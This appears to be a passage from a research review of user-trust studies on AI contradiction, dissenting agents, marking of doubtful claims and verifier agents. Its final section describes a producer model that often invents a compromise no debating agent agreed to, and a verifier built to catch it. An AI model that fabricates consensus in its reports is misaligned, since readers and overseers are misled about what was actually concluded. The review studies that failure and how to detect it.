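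Lower trust may not change what people intend to do. Schaffernak (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye doctor. Trust in the doctor's decision averaged 5.00 out of 7 when an AI had suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it had only highlighted parts of the images. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly between the two conditions (5.42 and 5.62).

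Most of these ratings also come from a single session with an unfamiliar system. The 192 users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) described trust as changing with experience. They often checked answers that mattered to them but accepted everyday ones unchecked. The councillor's opinion of a critic after one report may therefore be a poor predictor of how he will treat it after fifty reports.

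### One AI that contradicts itself

An early experiment, *One vs. Many*, found that contradictory answers made people rate an AI as less capable but may have made them read more carefully. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, answered three questions about the content, and rated the assistant's ability on a seven-point scale.

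The passages were edited GPT-3.5 answers. Some correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. No passage commented on another, so people saw one system contradict itself rather than a critic object to a producer's answer.

The table shows the estimated effect of a contradiction, in standard deviations.

| Passages | Rated ability of the AI | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Two | −0.18 | +0.11 |
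| Three | −0.13 | No significant effect |

These effects are small, and the effect on comprehension is less certain than it looks. People who read contradictory passages had about the same raw scores as people who read consistent ones, and a gain appeared only after Lee and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct. People also did much better on the main question when every passage was right, so the score seems to have counted knowing the true answer as comprehension. Some of the gain may therefore come from people rejecting a wrong passage rather than understanding the text better. Contradictions made no significant difference to scores on a detail that was the same in all the passages.

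Participants' comments support the idea that contradictions made them think. Several said they had stopped to compare the passages or had reconsidered what they had read. But when shown three passages, some simply followed the majority, and one was confident in the wrong answer because two of the three named Germany.

Most people who noticed a contradiction took it as a sign that the AI didn't understand the subject, but others still thought its reasoning was sound. Their behaviour changed in the same direction as the ratings. Among people whose first answer differed from the one most passages gave, 54 of 57 switched to that answer after consistent passages, compared with 38 of 54 after contradictory ones.

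Lee and colleagues then resampled their data to estimate what would happen with a more accurate AI. Its passages would contradict each other less often, so showing two of them would lower people's ratings of it less. Showing three still lowered the ratings at every level of accuracy, which could lead people to underrate a very capable system.

No one seems to have repeated this experiment with a current model. Swoopes and colleagues used a newer model than GPT-3.5, but they presented their work at a workshop in May 2024 and did not test comprehension. The result from *One vs. Many* also comes from a single question, which only about a fifth of people in a pilot test could answer without help. People who know a subject well might judge a contradiction differently.

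### Agents that disagree with the user

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied how the pattern of agreement among several agents affects people. They had 127 people from Britain and the United States each discuss two statements with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. One statement concerned values, such as whether customers must always leave a tip, and the other concerned facts, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family.

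Participants gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, once at the start and again after each of four rounds of messages. The researchers assigned each person to one of three patterns:

- In the majority pattern, all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- In the minority pattern, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them throughout.
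- In the gradual pattern, one agent opposed the participant at first. A second joined it in the third round and the last in the fourth.

Afterwards, participants rated the agents on seven qualities, including trust. We calculated the averages in the table from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical models. The first three rows cover only the factual statements, and the last covers both kinds of statement.

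| Measure | Majority | Minority | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of opinion change, in either direction | 31 | 24 | 18 |
| Net movement away from the first opinion | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Rise in confidence | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| Trust in the agents, out of 7 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

Three opposing agents changed people's opinions the most but did not reliably move them further toward the agents' side. Some people moved toward the agents, some became more certain of their original view, and many went back and forth. On questions of value, the pattern made little difference to how far opinions moved.

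The agents that moved opinions most were also the ones people trusted least, so a developer would get a poor idea of how strongly a panel of agents affected users from its trust ratings. People reported about the same pressure and the same change in their beliefs under all three patterns. Those reports fit the net movement in opinion, which did not differ reliably between the patterns, but they did not reflect the larger swings that three opponents caused.

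In the minority pattern, the trust score averages ratings of the dissenter and of the two agents that took the participant's side, so it may be higher simply because people liked being agreed with. Lee and Lee attribute the higher trust to the dissenting agent, but these averages don't establish that. Still, people rated the dissenter only slightly below the other two agents, a difference that could be due to chance. A lone opponent may therefore have earned more trust than each of three unanimous opponents, although they all behaved the same way.

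*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports participants' comments that suggest why. Some people dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent. Some thought unanimous agents seemed scripted. Participants found dissent persuasive when it included specific evidence, such as exact years and definitions, but thought a dissenter seemed stubborn when its disagreement was repeated or vague.

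The gradual pattern divided people too. Some took each new opponent as a sign that evidence was building, while others found the sudden switches confusing or suspected that someone had staged them. By the last round, confidence had risen more in this pattern than in the minority pattern. The shorter paper also describes majority consensus as inflating confidence, but the rise under the majority pattern did not differ reliably from the rises under the other two.

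A product that showed its whole review loop would resemble the gradual pattern, because the user would see the producer come to agree with the critic. The comments suggest that such a product should explain why the producer changed its answer. Lee and Lee also propose showing whether agents share sources, and requiring outside evidence before one agent adopts another's position. They have not tested either idea. The councillor would have good reason to want to know if the producer and critic had both relied on one manufacturer's page about the heat pump.

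Unlike critics in a review loop, the agents in this experiment contradicted the participant rather than another agent, and they kept to their assigned sides whether or not those sides were true.

### Hiding or marking doubtful claims

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared an unmarked answer with four ways of marking or hiding doubtful claims. Do and Geyer gave 148 fellow IBM employees four short biographies written by ChatGPT and asked them to imagine being journalists whose reputations depended on getting the facts right. Each person saw only one kind of display.

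| Display | What the councillor would see | Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Rated correctness of the answer, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked answer | "It works at −20 °C" | 3.22 | 3.15 |
| Doubtful text highlighted | The same words in orange | 3.23 | 2.78 |
| Reliable text highlighted | Everything except those words in blue | 3.31 | 3.17 |
| Doubtful text removed | "[..]" in place of the claim | 3.87 | 3.77 |
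| Doubtful text made vague | "It works in cold weather" | 3.87 | 3.78 |

People trusted the AI significantly more when the doubtful text was missing or vague than with any other display. But highlighting the text did not lower trust compared with leaving it unmarked, so the experiment provides no evidence that showing the objections reduced trust.

Another explanation for the higher trust is that people were reading a better answer. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong, and the researchers made sure that removing or blurring the doubtful text left none of these errors. People who read these versions were right to trust them more, and they also judged statements about the biographies more accurately than people who saw the doubtful text highlighted. The experiment can't separate the effect of hiding an objection from the effect of correcting the answer.

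Human annotators had labelled each fact as right or wrong, and Do and Geyer treated those labels as correct. A real critic would be less accurate. The critic from the theory section, which flags 70% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, would remove about ten of the 15 wrong facts in an average biography and two of the 19 right ones. About a fifth of the remaining facts would still be wrong and unmarked. Participants knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, so they were unlikely to notice if an important fact was missing.

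People rated how well they had worked with the AI at an average of 3.82 out of 5 when it removed doubtful text and 3.13 when it highlighted reliable text, the only significant difference between any two displays on this measure. This rating is the closest measure of preference available, because the study did not ask people which display they preferred. The displays did not differ significantly in how much people wanted to use the system again, so higher trust might not bring a product more users.

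Do and Geyer also cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025) in which a coding assistant highlighted the parts of its code that a programmer would probably need to edit. Some participants were confused about why the AI was pointing out its own mistakes and felt it should not show the mistakes at all. This reaction is reasonable if people assume that a system able to find an error can also fix it. An objection from a separate critic might confuse them less, particularly if the product explains that the two agents could not resolve their disagreement, but neither study tested this.

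As a compromise, Do and Geyer suggest hiding the doubtful text until the user moves the mouse over it. The councillor could then recover a correct claim that the critic had removed, if he thought to look.

### Trust in an adviser whom an AI contradicts

An objection can affect trust in the producer, the critic or the whole product, and a study may measure only one of these. *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured trust in the contradicted adviser. In the study, 135 adults in the United States talked about everyday stress with a chatbot that played a human doctor, Dr. Alex. According to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, the doctor recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

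When CareBot disagreed, people saw the medical question as more uncertain, which lowered their trust in the doctor. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible. These effects appeared mainly among people who thought the doctor seemed human. The effect of disagreement on uncertainty was especially strong among people who believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

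The paper's abstract and the university's announcement conflict on whether CareBot's agreement or its disagreement made the doctor seem lazier. According to the abstract, it was agreement, which is plausible because a doctor who needs an AI to confirm a routine recommendation may seem to be avoiding work.

In the councillor's research tool, the producer corresponds to the doctor and the critic to CareBot. The study suggests that the councillor would trust the producer less after an objection, but it doesn't show whether he would trust the whole tool less. He might trust it more because its critic raises objections. The effect on his trust in the producer could also be weaker, because most research tools don't present the producer as a person.

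S. Shyam Sundar, who co-wrote the study, recommends that doctors explain why an AI might disagree, for example because its data may come mainly from patients unlike the one being treated. A critic could similarly say that its objection rests on a page about an older heat pump. The experiment did not test such explanations.

A general record of agreement may be less reassuring than agreement on the case at hand. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 people read a doctor's profile that reported 90% agreement with either AI systems or human experts. Neither type of agreement significantly changed how credible the doctor seemed or whether people intended to visit the doctor. Among people without strongly positive beliefs about machines, agreement with AI made the doctor seem less competent and less trustworthy. A notice that the critic approves 90% of the producer's work could have a similar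 effect on a sceptical councillor.

People may care more about whether the two judgements are independent. In a second experiment, with 570 people, Schaffernak varied when the imaginary doctor looked at an AI's suggested diagnosis. When the doctor saw the suggestion and the images together, people trusted the decision less than one made with simple image highlighting. The difference disappeared when the doctor formed a view from the images before reading the suggestion. Participants weren't told whether the doctor and the AI agreed. But a product might gain some trust by telling users that its critic works without seeing the producer's reasoning, as some critics do to avoid being persuaded by it.

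### A verifier agent's own report

No published study appears to have measured people's trust in a critic agent's objections while they used a working multi-agent system. Such a study would need separate trust ratings for the producer, the critic and the product, and would need to include some objections that were false alarms.

The closest study is Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*. In its experiment, several agents debate how to spend a fixed budget in a simulated crisis, and then a producer, Gemini 3 Flash, writes up the group's conclusion. The producer's instructions push it toward a consensus and give it no way to report that there is none, so it often invents a compromise that none of the agents agreed to.

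A verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks each sentence against the record of the debate and the documents the agents used. It gives the draft a score:

sentences with support / all sentences

The draft passes at 0.95 or higher, so a 20-sentence draft can pass with one unsupported sentence. If the draft fails, the producer rewrites it using the verifier's list of unsupported sentences. If no draft passes within three attempts, the system publishes a "divergence report" instead of an answer, which shows readers the verifier's objections by listing the unresolved claims and the conflicting sources.

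Masłowski and Chudziak showed 33 people the debate records from two scenarios. For each scenario, participants compared an ordinary summary with the verified system's report, without being told which was which. In a dispute over energy, they trusted the two about equally. In a deadlocked dispute, where the verified system had published a divergence report, average trust was 3.27 out of 5 for that report and 2.45 for the ordinary summary, which had invented a compromise. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Two thirds of participants found the ordinary summaries more fluent and diplomatic, so good writing did not guarantee trust.

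This is encouraging for products that show disagreement, but the experiment's conditions favoured showing it. The compromise was false, and participants had the debate record to prove it. The councillor would usually see only the finished report, and might well prefer a confident one. The experiment also didn't include a false alarm, in which the verifier reports a deadlock although the summary was sound.

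The sample was also small and consisted mostly of students and graduates from technical fields. According to the paper's abstract, over 75% of users preferred the report that admitted failure, but the results section gives 75.8% as the share who found it more faithful to the evidence. These measures differ, because a reader can find a report more faithful and still prefer one that recommends a decision.

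People might also react differently if they saw such reports often. In the researchers' simulations, the system failed to produce an acceptable summary in 75% of debates with severe conflict and 60% of those with mild conflict. A user might admire the first admission of failure but give up on the tool after the tenth. A rating collected after two scenarios cannot measure that change.
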